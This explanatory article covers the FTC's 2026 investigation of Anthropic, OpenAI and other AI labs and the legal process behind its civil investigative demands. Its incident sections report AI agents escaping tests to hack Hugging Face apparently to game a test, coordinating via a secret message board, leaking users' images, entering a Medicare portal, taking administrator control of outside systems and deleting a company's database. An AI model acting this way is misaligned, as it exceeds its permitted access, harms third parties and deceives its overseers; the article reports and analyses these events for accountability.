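# The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 investigation of AI labs and the White House accord on self-policing

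## What is the FTC investigating, and how did the investigation become public?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces federal consumer-protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over harm their products may cause consumers. The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026, a day after executives of the leading AI companies met President Donald Trump at the White House and signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. The investigation began before the accord, probably by ten weeks or more, although much of the early coverage presented the two together. In October the FTC issued its first compulsory demands for documents and testimony. An investigation of this kind is a search for evidence and may end without any charge.

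### The agency and the law it enforces

Fortune (2024) described the FTC as the "antitrust and consumer protection agency". Along with the Justice Department, it polices competition between companies. It also pursues businesses that cheat or harm their customers. Congress created the agency in 1914 through the FTC Act, and Section 5 of that act forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Deception means, roughly, misleading reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Unfairness means causing them substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Curi (2026) notes in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the conduct covered ranges from how companies charge for services to allegations that they misled their users.

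Section 5 is not specific to AI, which is the main difference between the investigation and what people usually mean by regulating AI. A new law for the industry would bind every company it covered from then on, and it could require things that no present law requires, such as a safety test before a model's release. In a Section 5 investigation, FTC staff collect evidence of what particular companies have already done and told the public, then compare it with a general standard that also applies to other industries. If the agency wins a case, the order binds only the company in that case. Other companies may change their practices in response, but the order doesn't require them to.

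Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, seems to think that existing law is enough and that the FTC should use it. At a Reuters event the week before the news broke, he warned that established companies could enlist Washington to "build a wall and a moat around their existing technologies", according to Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026). He also doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits to AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But he suggested that developers should be liable when the AI systems they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking somebody, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

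The agency had looked into AI companies several times before 2026. In July 2023 it sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records, on claims that the company had put personal reputations and data at risk, according to Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023). In January 2024 it issued subpoenas about more than $19 billion in investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, as part of a competition study of their ties to Anthropic and OpenAI, Fortune reported. In September 2025, with Ferguson already chair, the FTC turned to chatbots and children and asked how companies make money from users' attention, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). The 2026 investigation was new in addressing the conduct of AI systems that act on their own, and Reuters called it the first official US regulatory action to deal with "rogue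 AI agents".

### AI labs and AI agents

An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The labs at the centre of this investigation sell products to the public, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which is why a consumer-protection agency can investigate them. Many businesses that work with AI are not labs in this sense, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. Hugging Face is part of this story because it was the victim of a break-in.

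An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using software and the internet, with little human direction. A plain chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent that has to fetch some data may search for it, write a small program, run it, read the error message and try another way to reach the data. This persistence makes agents useful, but it also explains how they can enter systems they weren't told to enter. The Associated Press, in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), summarized the preceding months' disclosures that agents had exceeded their instructions, got online and broken into websites outside the companies. The best known was OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems.

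Agents also make it harder to define "consumer". A person misled by a chatbot is usually the lab's customer, but an agent that breaks into a website may injure a company, or a member of the public who has never used the lab's products.

### How the news came out

The New York Post first reported the investigation on Wednesday 30 September 2026. It said Ferguson was preparing civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for documents, written answers or testimony (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*).

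Other newsrooms reported the investigation within hours. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) is timestamped 11:07 a.m. Eastern and reports the agency's confirmation. Reuters, which had published its account by 11:21, cited a senior FTC official whom the agency's press office did not name. Early in the afternoon, ABC News published *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), then a single sentence citing "a source familiar with the investigations". A later version identified the source as a senior FTC official, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a small site's summary of the coverage. The Associated Press and Walker of Axios each got confirmation from an FTC spokesperson. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered these outlets' requests for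 comment that day.

The news site Semafor ran two items. Capelouto and Gold (2026), *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, appeared at 2:51 p.m. METR is a nonprofit research group that tests what advanced AI models can do and how dangerous they may be. Ruberry (2026), *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, followed at 6:22 p.m. and placed the investigation "one day after" the White House accord. Some accounts date the news to 1 October, which is a day late, probably because of reposts. For example, Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026) went up on 1 October but quotes a CNBC report from the day before.

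### When the investigation began

News of the investigation broke one day after the accord, but the investigation began before the accord, according to the reports that address its starting date. Ruberry writes that the FTC "will" probe AI firms, which suggests a new decision, and Raw Story's headline places the opening of the probe after the deal. A reader of either could wrongly conclude that the government accepted the companies' promise on Tuesday and changed its mind on Wednesday.

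| Source | What it reports about the start | What follows if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News | The FTC "first opened" the probe "this summer" | June to September 2026 |
| Associated Press, relaying the New York Post | Underway "for months" | July or earlier, most naturally |
| Walker | Underway "for weeks", and older than OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face | Before late July |
| Capelouto and Gold | Launched "earlier this year", before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue | Before the incident itself, so earlier still |
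| Reuters | Ferguson had concerns about the companies before the Hugging Face hack | No date for the investigation |

By Walker's account, the investigation began before OpenAI's disclosure, which Axios was reporting on 21 July. That was about ten weeks before news of the investigation broke on 30 September, so the investigation had been running for more than two months by then, which is consistent with both "weeks" and "months". Since CBS News says "this summer", the investigation most likely opened in June or the first three weeks of July 2026.

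The Reuters account deserves caution because, taken alone, it is consistent with an investigation that began only after the Hugging Face attack. The official it cites spoke of Ferguson's concerns and said the attack had made the matter more urgent, but a chairman can be concerned about an industry long before staff open an investigation. The accounts by Walker and by Capelouto and Gold do place the investigation before the attack. Both appeared on a day when most of the detail traced back to the Post or to unnamed officials, however, so they may not be independent of each other.

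The investigation almost certainly began before the accord. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) repeated the summer date two weeks later, and no outlet that gives a starting date puts it after 29 September. The investigation probably also predates OpenAI's July disclosure, but the FTC has not given an exact day in any of these reports. Some stories may use the future tense because the FTC had not yet sent its formal demands on 30 September, so the part of the investigation that would affect the companies most was still to come.

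The accord may still have affected when the investigation was disclosed. Officials who had kept quiet about it all summer were talking to several newsrooms within a day of the signing. They may have wanted to show that the government was doing more than accepting promises, or the Post may simply have had its story ready that week, but it is unclear from the coverage which explanation is right.

### What the agency said on the record

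On 30 September, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, but declined to tell the Associated Press anything more. The spokesperson did not name the other companies or say what conduct had prompted the investigation.

Almost everything else in that day's coverage came from anonymous sources. An official told Reuters that the investigation was industry-wide and that the FTC planned to demand information and compel testimony from executives, at METR as well as at the labs. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the later version of ABC News' story, an official said that the agency could issue formal demands; ABC described the subject as alleged unfair or deceptive acts. According to Deutscher (2026), in *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*, a New York Times source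 confirmed the interest in unfair or deceptive practices, and the newspaper reported that the FTC would "probably" look at whether rogue agents had harmed consumers. Deutscher also mentions users' photographs and medical records as possible subjects, but the agency had confirmed neither, and the medical records are the reporter's own conjecture.

Raw Story reports that the Washington Post's source, again a senior agency official, asked for anonymity because the FTC had not made the investigation public. That reason is odd, since an FTC spokesperson was confirming the investigation to reporters the same day, but it suggests that the agency had not planned an announcement and was reacting to the Post.

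The unnamed officials turned out to be well informed about the agency's plans. The FTC sent demands for documents to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October, and its spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, which a spokesperson confirmed for Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The officials' account of motives is harder to check. The claim that Ferguson was worried before the Hugging Face attack rests on one anonymous official at his own agency, who had an obvious interest in showing that the FTC was ahead of events. The claim may well be true, but it is much less well supported than the existence of the investigation, which the agency confirmed.

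### Main dates

- **June or July 2026 (probable):** the FTC opens the investigation.
- **29 September 2026:** President Trump and AI executives sign the White House accord.
- **30 September 2026:** the New York Post reports the investigation and an FTC spokesperson confirms it.
- **14 October 2026:** the FTC sends its first civil investigative demands, to Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **26 October 2026:** the FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives.
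- **By 26 October 2026:** Anthropic has filed its S-1, the document a company files with US securities regulators before selling shares to the public, and has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models.

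## Which incidents led the FTC to look at AI labs?

The official who spoke to Reuters said the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made the matter more urgent for the FTC. But the investigation had probably begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack, and nearly all the other known break-ins by AI agents became public after that disclosure. They help explain why the FTC continued the investigation, but Andrew Ferguson's earlier concerns are a better guide to why it began.

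### Ferguson's concerns before July 2026

Reuters does not report what those earlier worries were. Ferguson's public statements in 2025 and 2026 were mostly about children, fraud and false claims about AI products. In May 2025 he told a House committee that the FTC needed more resources to enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers nonconsensual AI-made intimate images, according to the law firm Mintz's *FTC Chair Ferguson Tells Congress Agency Needs Extra Resources* (2025). In June 2026 he said that the agency would also use its study of chatbots and children, begun in September 2025, to inform its enforcement strategy on chatbots, according to Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*.

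Ferguson was more reserved about AI in general. On 15 April 2026 he told lawmakers that the FTC would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-assisted fraud but should not become a general regulator of the technology (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). On 1 July the agency proposed a policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) traces the proposal to an executive order that told the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when developers alter a model's outputs to satisfy state laws. The proposal is therefore better evidence of the White House's priorities than of Ferguson's.

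None of this concerns agents that break into other people's computers. If Ferguson really was worried about Anthropic and OpenAI before July, he was most likely worried about chatbots and children, or about what the companies told their customers. This is a guess from the public record, and he may have had other concerns he kept private.

At least one accident with an AI agent happened before the investigation opened. In late April 2026, a coding agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, a consultant's commentary, that the deletion took about nine seconds and that most headlines called it a case of AI gone rogue. PocketOS was using the agent in its own business, so it was closer to the usual idea of a wronged customer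 than most of the later victims were. But no official has connected the case with the investigation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on its models when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model. A personal blog, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, gives the dates from Hugging Face's findings. The first action Hugging Face could recover took place on 9 July. The agents entered its production systems, which run its live service, on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions.

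OpenAI disclosed the attack eight days later. At a security conference on 5 August, it revealed that the agents had coordinated through a secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report. By then OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents had also entered other third parties' environments and that it had missed several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

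On the same day, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the attack. Fortune reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, the week of the attack. The analysis therefore can't be used to check OpenAI's public account of the weeks before, when the company missed the warning signs, and those weeks may matter more to an investigator.

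There is little evidence that the attack harmed consumers. No customer data was stolen, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), but this is an AI-generated summary on the organization's incident monitor, not a finding by investigators. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, lists a news report in which an executive said that OpenAI's agent had compromised a customer of a second technology firm. The clear victim is Hugging Face, which had to investigate the break-in and repair the damage.

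### ChatGPT users' images and Australian health data

A better example of consumer harm came out on 25 September, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had posted images belonging to ChatGPT users on outside websites at least 53 times. Deutscher explains that the agents took the images from an OpenAI training dataset that includes what people type and upload to the consumer versions of ChatGPT. Users can opt out of this use of their data through a setting.

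These people were OpenAI's own customers, so they count as consumers without stretching the definition. They gave pictures to a chatbot, and software under OpenAI's control put the pictures on sites the customers hadn't chosen. A single image may have caused no measurable loss, and Deutscher's account doesn't give the number of people or describe the pictures. Still, what OpenAI had told users would happen to their uploads is an ordinary question for the FTC.

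The Australian breach is more serious for relations between governments and companies, but its effect on individuals is less clear. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Deutscher describes the target as Australia's healthcare statistics agency, reports that agents downloaded non-public data, and says it was the first such incident OpenAI had disclosed that involved a government body. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. Whether any Australian lost privacy depends on whether the files identified patients.

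OpenAI kept disclosing cases of misbehaving agents after the FTC confirmed its investigation. By 16 October the company had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Separately, iTnews' *Former US regulator says AI companies not exempt from current law* mentions a "hacking spree" by OpenAI agents at RubyGems, a public library of code that programmers build into their own software.

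### Anthropic's security tests

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to review its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic had been unaware of it for about three months, and two of the organizations had not noticed anything either (Brinsa, *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, 2026).

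A fourth case followed on 9 September. Anthropic had missed it when it first searched 141,000 test transcripts with the help of AI agents, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. The size of the second search is reassuring, although the first had missed one case in four.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident from its own tests. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly acted on the live internet without permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the model had internet access by design in this case, so a faulty connection can't explain the incident.

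Anthropic gave more details in its S-1 filing in October. According to the summary in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026), four models reached real systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them, an early version, took administrator control of an outside party's system, changed its settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic wrote that it had notified everyone affected. These are almost certainly the four cases that Anthropic had announced between July and September, since the number and the cause match, although Almazora calls them "previously undisclosed".

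That person is the only one known to have been affected in the four cases, and may never have used Claude. Almazora mentions no loss beyond the viewing. An additional disclosure on 25 October had even less to do with consumers. Claude had got around a paywall and collected voter counts for the state of Georgia without human authorization, but the counts were public totals, not records of individual voters.

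### Meta and Google

*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) lists Meta and Google alongside the two labs that the FTC has named. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test. Google's case followed in September and affected three companies, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The known victims in both cases are businesses, and it is unclear whether any of their customers were harmed.

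### What the FTC could have known when it began

The table puts the incidents in the order in which they became public and marks the probable start of the investigation.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | Late April 2026 | Apparently soon afterwards, in the press | A small business lost data |
| *Investigation probably opens* | *June or July 2026* | | |
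| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 21 July, by OpenAI | No customer data stolen, on the available evidence |
| First three Claude cases | From April | 30 July, by Anthropic | One person's data viewed, across all four Claude cases |
| Claude Mythos 5 in a British test | By early August | 4 August, by the UK AI Security Institute | Unknown |
| Meta's model | By August | August, by Meta | Unclear; the victim was a company |
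| Fourth Claude case | By early September | 9 September, by Anthropic | See the first three Claude cases |
| Google's Gemini | By September | September, by Google | Unclear; the victims were companies |
| ChatGPT users' images | By September | 25 September, by OpenAI | Yes: users' images posted on outside sites |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | Late September, by OpenAI | Unclear; officials called direct effects minor |
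| Georgia voter counts | By October | 25 October, by Anthropic | None apparent; the totals were public |

Several of these events, including the earliest Claude break-in and the Medicare breach, happened before the FTC began its investigation. But Anthropic did not find its own cases until late July, so it could hardly have told the agency about them before then. CyberScoop reported, however, that according to OpenAI's technical report, the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. The FTC could in principle have heard about it from someone inside OpenAI, but no outlet has reported that it did.

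### How the companies explain the incidents

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers want. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes "reward hacking" as a common problem in training and testing. A model that hacks its reward gets a high score in a way the task's designers never intended, like a student who steals the answer key. OpenAI also calls persistence valuable but warns that it can make misalignment worse. A persistent model may keep looking for ways around obstacles, including those that exist for safety.

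The company also accepted some blame, admitting that early signs of misbehaviour "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. This is the most damaging part of its account, because overlooking repeated warnings is harder to defend than facing a new problem that came without any.

Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to a mistake in the test setup. It had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment left them connected. As Anthropic says is standard for such tests, the models were also running without the safeguards against hacking that it builds into its released products. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings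 were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

These are the companies' own accounts, and both have reasons to present the causes as technical and fixable. Anthropic's account may get the more thorough outside check, because the company agreed to give METR an initial eight weeks to examine transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. Anthropic also suspended some security tests on unreleased models after the incidents, according to Almazora.

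### Ferguson's remark on liability

Ferguson gave a simpler explanation at a Reuters event in Austin, Texas, on 25 September 2026, five days before the news of the investigation broke. Reuters paraphrased him as suggesting that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in security tests hack someone, and other accounts of the event give his reasoning. He argued that people don't normally treat a tool as the problem when it has only done what its user wanted. Brinsa reports that he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman. Ferguson also said that when companies had claimed a system was out of human control, the audit trails (the logs of what it was told and what it did) later showed it following instructions.

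Ferguson's conference remark shows how he was thinking days before his agency confirmed the investigation, but it isn't a rule, and whether any of these incidents broke the law is a separate question. *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for the privacy profession's trade association, treats the speech as part of a shift in the administration's message after the Hugging Face incident. Until then, Ferguson had been lenient towards AI developers. As a commissioner in September 2024, he dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Under his chairmanship, the agency cancelled its order against the company in December 2025.

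Brinsa thinks the two positions are consistent, and has the better argument. In the Rytr case, Ferguson objected to punishing a company because customers might misuse a product that also had lawful uses. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was running the agents itself, so no customer was involved. Ferguson had also objected to acting on speculative harm, but by September 2026 several organizations had suffered break-ins.

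His claim about the audit trails is weaker. It fits Anthropic's four cases, because the company had assigned its models hacking exercises and they did hack, although the targets were real. It fits the Hugging Face case much less well. OpenAI gave its agents a test to pass, but Johnson reports that nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or any other leading AI company directed or even suggested that agents should hack the victims. If the agents were following instructions simply because they had been told to score well, then almost anything an agent does toward its goal counts as following instructions, and the audit trail proves very little. The case against OpenAI would be stronger if it were based on the warning signs the company missed.

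Ferguson also suggested in Austin that the FTC's power over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers, according to *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026). This suggestion may prove more useful to the agency because an investigator would not need to settle whether an agent obeyed or disobeyed anyone. The investigator would ask when OpenAI learned that its agents had entered the Medicare portal or posted users' images, and how long it then waited before telling the people affected.

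## Whom is the FTC investigating, and what has it demanded?

The FTC has named two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and on 14 October 2026 it sent each a civil investigative demand for documents. It says it is investigating other AI companies too, but has not named them, and no outlet had identified them by early December. Several newsrooms listed METR, the nonprofit research group that tests AI models, alongside the labs, but METR is more likely to be a source of evidence than a suspect.

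### The named and unnamed companies

On 30 September the FTC's spokesperson declined to name any further companies to CNBC (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*). An unnamed official told the New York Post that Andrew Ferguson was investigating "the leading AI firms", and the unnamed official who spoke to Reuters called the investigation industry-wide. Google and Meta are obvious candidates because both have confirmed that their models entered other companies' systems during tests, but no outlet has reported that either company received a demand.

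A slightly better clue came on 26 October, when the spokesperson told Curi that people at AI companies other than Anthropic had received demands to testify. OpenAI was the only other company that had received a demand for documents by then. If the plural "companies" is accurate, the FTC had already approached people at at least one company besides these two. But Curi was paraphrasing the spokesperson, so the plural is weak evidence.

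Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI grew out of a nonprofit, but the company that sells ChatGPT is a business. The FTC Act applies to it as it does to any other business, though METR's position under the Act is different.

### METR's work and its part in the incidents

METR, based in Berkeley, California, gives AI models tasks, many of them in programming, and compares the results with those of skilled people. It is best known for estimating how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time the task takes a person. Some labs also let METR test unreleased models and review the labs' own risk assessments. METR has no legal power over the labs, so it can examine only what they agree to show it.

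Deutscher reports that METR helped OpenAI investigate the attack on Hugging Face and that Anthropic later hired it to review the incidents involving Claude. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. He committed Anthropic to giving this access whether or not the other companies agreed.

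Gyges (2026) harshly criticized the proposal in a newsletter post, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which could revoke whatever authority it gave METR. Some of the evidence comes from METR, which has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges writes that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standard that applies to accountants.

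Gyges is right about formal independence, but METR's lack of authority is the more serious problem. OpenAI, for example, limited the outside analysis of the Hugging Face attack to one week, which an FTC investigator would not have to accept. METR is a weak auditor because of its closeness to the labs, but it may be a useful witness for the same reason, since its staff have seen records and spoken to employees that outsiders have not.

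### Suspect or source of evidence?

Under the headline "FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR", Capelouto and Gold of Semafor wrote that the agency was investigating the top labs "and a prominent safety watchdog" over the potential dangers of their technology. That can't be quite right for METR, which sells no AI model to consumers. CBS News reported only that the FTC planned to request information from the companies, including METR. The official who spoke to Reuters also described a plan to obtain information and testimony, and did not accuse METR of anything.

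All these accounts are compatible if the FTC intended to send METR a demand and some journalists treated every recipient as a target. Curi's reporting supports this reading. In mid-October, a person familiar with the investigation told Curi that demands would go to "third party AI organizations" later. The phrase fits METR, and lawyers normally use "third party" for someone who holds evidence about somebody else's conduct.

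METR probably has a good deal of such evidence. It may have transcripts of what the agents did, notes of interviews with lab employees, and correspondence about what each lab would let it examine. FTC staff could compare this material with the labs' public accounts. For example, if a lab told customers that outside experts had checked its models, METR would know what the check covered.

A case against METR is conceivable, because the FTC has pursued an organization that vouched for others before. In 2014 it charged TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites, with failing more than 1,000 times to conduct the annual checks it had promised. But TRUSTe was a for-profit business by then and sold its seal as a sign that consumers could trust a site. METR publishes research reports, often with long discussions of their limitations, and no outlet has reported an allegation that it misled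 anyone.

METR also runs AI agents itself, so its own tests could in principle have caused break-ins. In a security update of 31 August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed a case, so METR's initial scan may also have missed something. The same update described two incidents in which METR was the victim. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to its account for publicly available models and ran up a substantial bill in credits, and in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believed that the attackers had obtained no sensitive information. Its security would matter to the labs whose confidential material it holds, but it has no obvious link to consumers.

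Curi's source described the investigation as focused on consumer protection, and none of the reported demands concerns competition. Competition law could also be a reason for the FTC's interest, though. Ferguson distrusts the labs' requests for antitrust exemptions. Amodei wants evaluators such as METR to verify any commitments to limit the pace of AI development, and the FTC could investigate an agreement of that kind.

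### How far the FTC's powers reach over a nonprofit

The FTC Act limits whom the agency can charge much more strictly than whom it can ask for evidence. Section 5 applies to "persons, partnerships, or corporations", and the act defines a corporation as a body organized to carry on business for its own or its members' profit. A genuine charity does not meet this definition.

Registering as a nonprofit does not by itself exempt an organization from the FTC's authority, because courts look at what the organization does. A sham charity that enriches its founders can count as a business. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court also held that the agency could act against a nonprofit association of dentists because it gave its profit-making members substantial economic benefits, through help with insurance, financing and lobbying.

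METR does not look much like the dentists' association, because it raises donations and the labs are not its members. An FTC lawyer might argue that METR's reviews are a commercial service, particularly if Anthropic paid for the review that Deutscher says the company hired METR to do. METR has said in the past that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to their models. One paid review would probably not make a research charity a business. If the FTC brought a case against METR, the first argument in court would be about whether the agency had jurisdiction.

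None of this would help METR refuse a demand for evidence. Section 20 of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. 57b-1) lets the agency send a civil investigative demand to any "person" who may have relevant material. "Person" here includes individuals, associations and any other legal entity, including nonprofits. The FTC must be investigating conduct that Section 5 could cover, such as a lab's, but it does not have to suspect the recipient of that conduct. A confidentiality agreement with a lab would not normally excuse METR from answering either.

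A nonprofit can still resist a demand on other grounds, such as retaliation. In May 2025 the FTC sent a demand to Media Matters, a nonprofit that monitors conservative media, in an investigation of possible advertising boycotts. A federal judge blocked it that August in an early ruling, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. METR would need evidence of a similar motive, and none has been reported.

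### How a civil investigative demand works

Journalists usually call these demands subpoenas. The difference matters little to the recipient, but since 1980 Congress has required the FTC to use civil investigative demands when it compels evidence about unfair or deceptive practices. Section 20 and the agency's rules set out the procedure.

**Authorization.** The commissioners first pass a resolution that describes the subject of an investigation and permits compulsory demands. A commissioner must then sign each demand, and the commission cannot delegate this power to staff. The resolution does not have to be specific to the companies under investigation. In November 2023 the commissioners approved a ten-year resolution covering products and services that use AI. The FTC has not said which resolution it is using now, but if the 2023 resolution is still in force, Ferguson could have signed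 the October demands without a new vote.

The FTC delivers the demand to the recipient with a copy of the resolution. The demand must describe the documents clearly enough for the recipient to identify them, set a deadline for handing them over, and state the nature of the suspected conduct and the law that applies. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore know more than the public does about what the FTC suspects, although courts have let the agency describe its suspicions in very broad terms.

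The recipient's lawyers must meet FTC staff within 14 days of receiving the demand, unless the agency grants an extension. They discuss which employees' files to search, what period to cover, how to deliver the data and what the company may withhold as legally privileged. Staff can agree to narrow a request or postpone a deadline. Most bargaining happens in these talks, because companies usually prefer a narrower demand to a public fight.

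A recipient that still objects can file a **petition to quash**, which asks the commission to cancel or limit the demand. The petition is due within 20 days of service, or by the date for handing over the documents if that comes sooner, though staff can extend the deadline. The commission normally considers only objections that the recipient has already raised in the talks. The obvious weakness of this remedy is that the commissioners review a demand that one of them signed. Filing also has a drawback for a company that wants privacy, because the petition and the commission's ruling go on the public record, except for any parts the agency agrees to keep confidential.

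**Documents and testimony.** Someone with knowledge of the facts must swear that the company has produced everything the demand requires. The FTC can also require written answers or sworn testimony. Witnesses testify in private before an officer who can administer oaths, and a stenographer records the testimony. A witness may bring a lawyer and may decline to answer on legal grounds such as the right against self-incrimination.

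**Confidentiality.** The FTC cannot publish the material it obtains just to satisfy public curiosity, and the material is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The agency can use it in a case and cannot withhold it from Congress. It may also share the material with state law-enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential and use it only for official purposes. State access could matter for OpenAI, which eight state attorneys general sued under consumer-protection laws on the day the demands went out. The rules do not stop the recipient of a demand from disclosing it.

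To enforce a demand, the FTC has to ask a federal district court to order compliance. It cannot fine a company for ignoring the demand, but a company that disobeys the court risks punishment for contempt. Judges rarely refuse to order compliance. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the agency needs to show little more than that the investigation is within its authority, that the demand is not too vague and that the information is reasonably relevant. It does not have to show that anyone probably broke the law. A recipient usually can't sue first to have the demand cancelled, because courts consider such a suit premature until the FTC asks for enforcement. Media Matters was able to sue first by arguing that the demand was already harming its freedom of speech.

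The table applies the standard time limits to the demands for documents, assuming the companies received the demands on 14 October and nobody agreed to an extension.

| Step | Standard time limit | Date for the October demands |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting with FTC staff | 14 days after receipt | 28 October 2026 |
| Petition to quash | 20 days after service, or the date for producing documents if sooner | 3 November 2026 at the latest |
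| Commission's ruling on a petition | 40 days after filing | Mid-December 2026, for a petition filed on the last day |
| Handing over documents | The date in the demand | Not public |

### The demands of 14 October

Each demand runs to more than 50 pages, according to Curi's source, compared with 20 for the one the FTC sent OpenAI in 2023. The agency asked for marketing materials and for documents about security incidents, safeguarding practices, and privacy policies. The length and most of the details come from that one anonymous source, because the spokesperson who confirmed the demands to CBS News said only that they concerned potential consumer-protection violations.

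Anthropic's S-1 filing supports much of that person's account. According to Almazora, Anthropic disclosed that it had received a civil investigative demand from the FTC in October, seeking material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. This list is similar enough to the one from Curi's source to suggest that the source had read the demand or spoken to somebody who had. The S-1 is stronger evidence because investors and regulators can sue a company over false statements in one. But it describes only the demand to Anthropic, so the account of what OpenAI's demand contains still depends on Curi's source.

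To show that a company misled people, FTC staff need both its marketing materials and privacy policies, which record what it told customers, and its files on incidents and safeguards, which record what it did and knew. For instance, they can now compare OpenAI's privacy policies with its records of the incident involving ChatGPT users' images.

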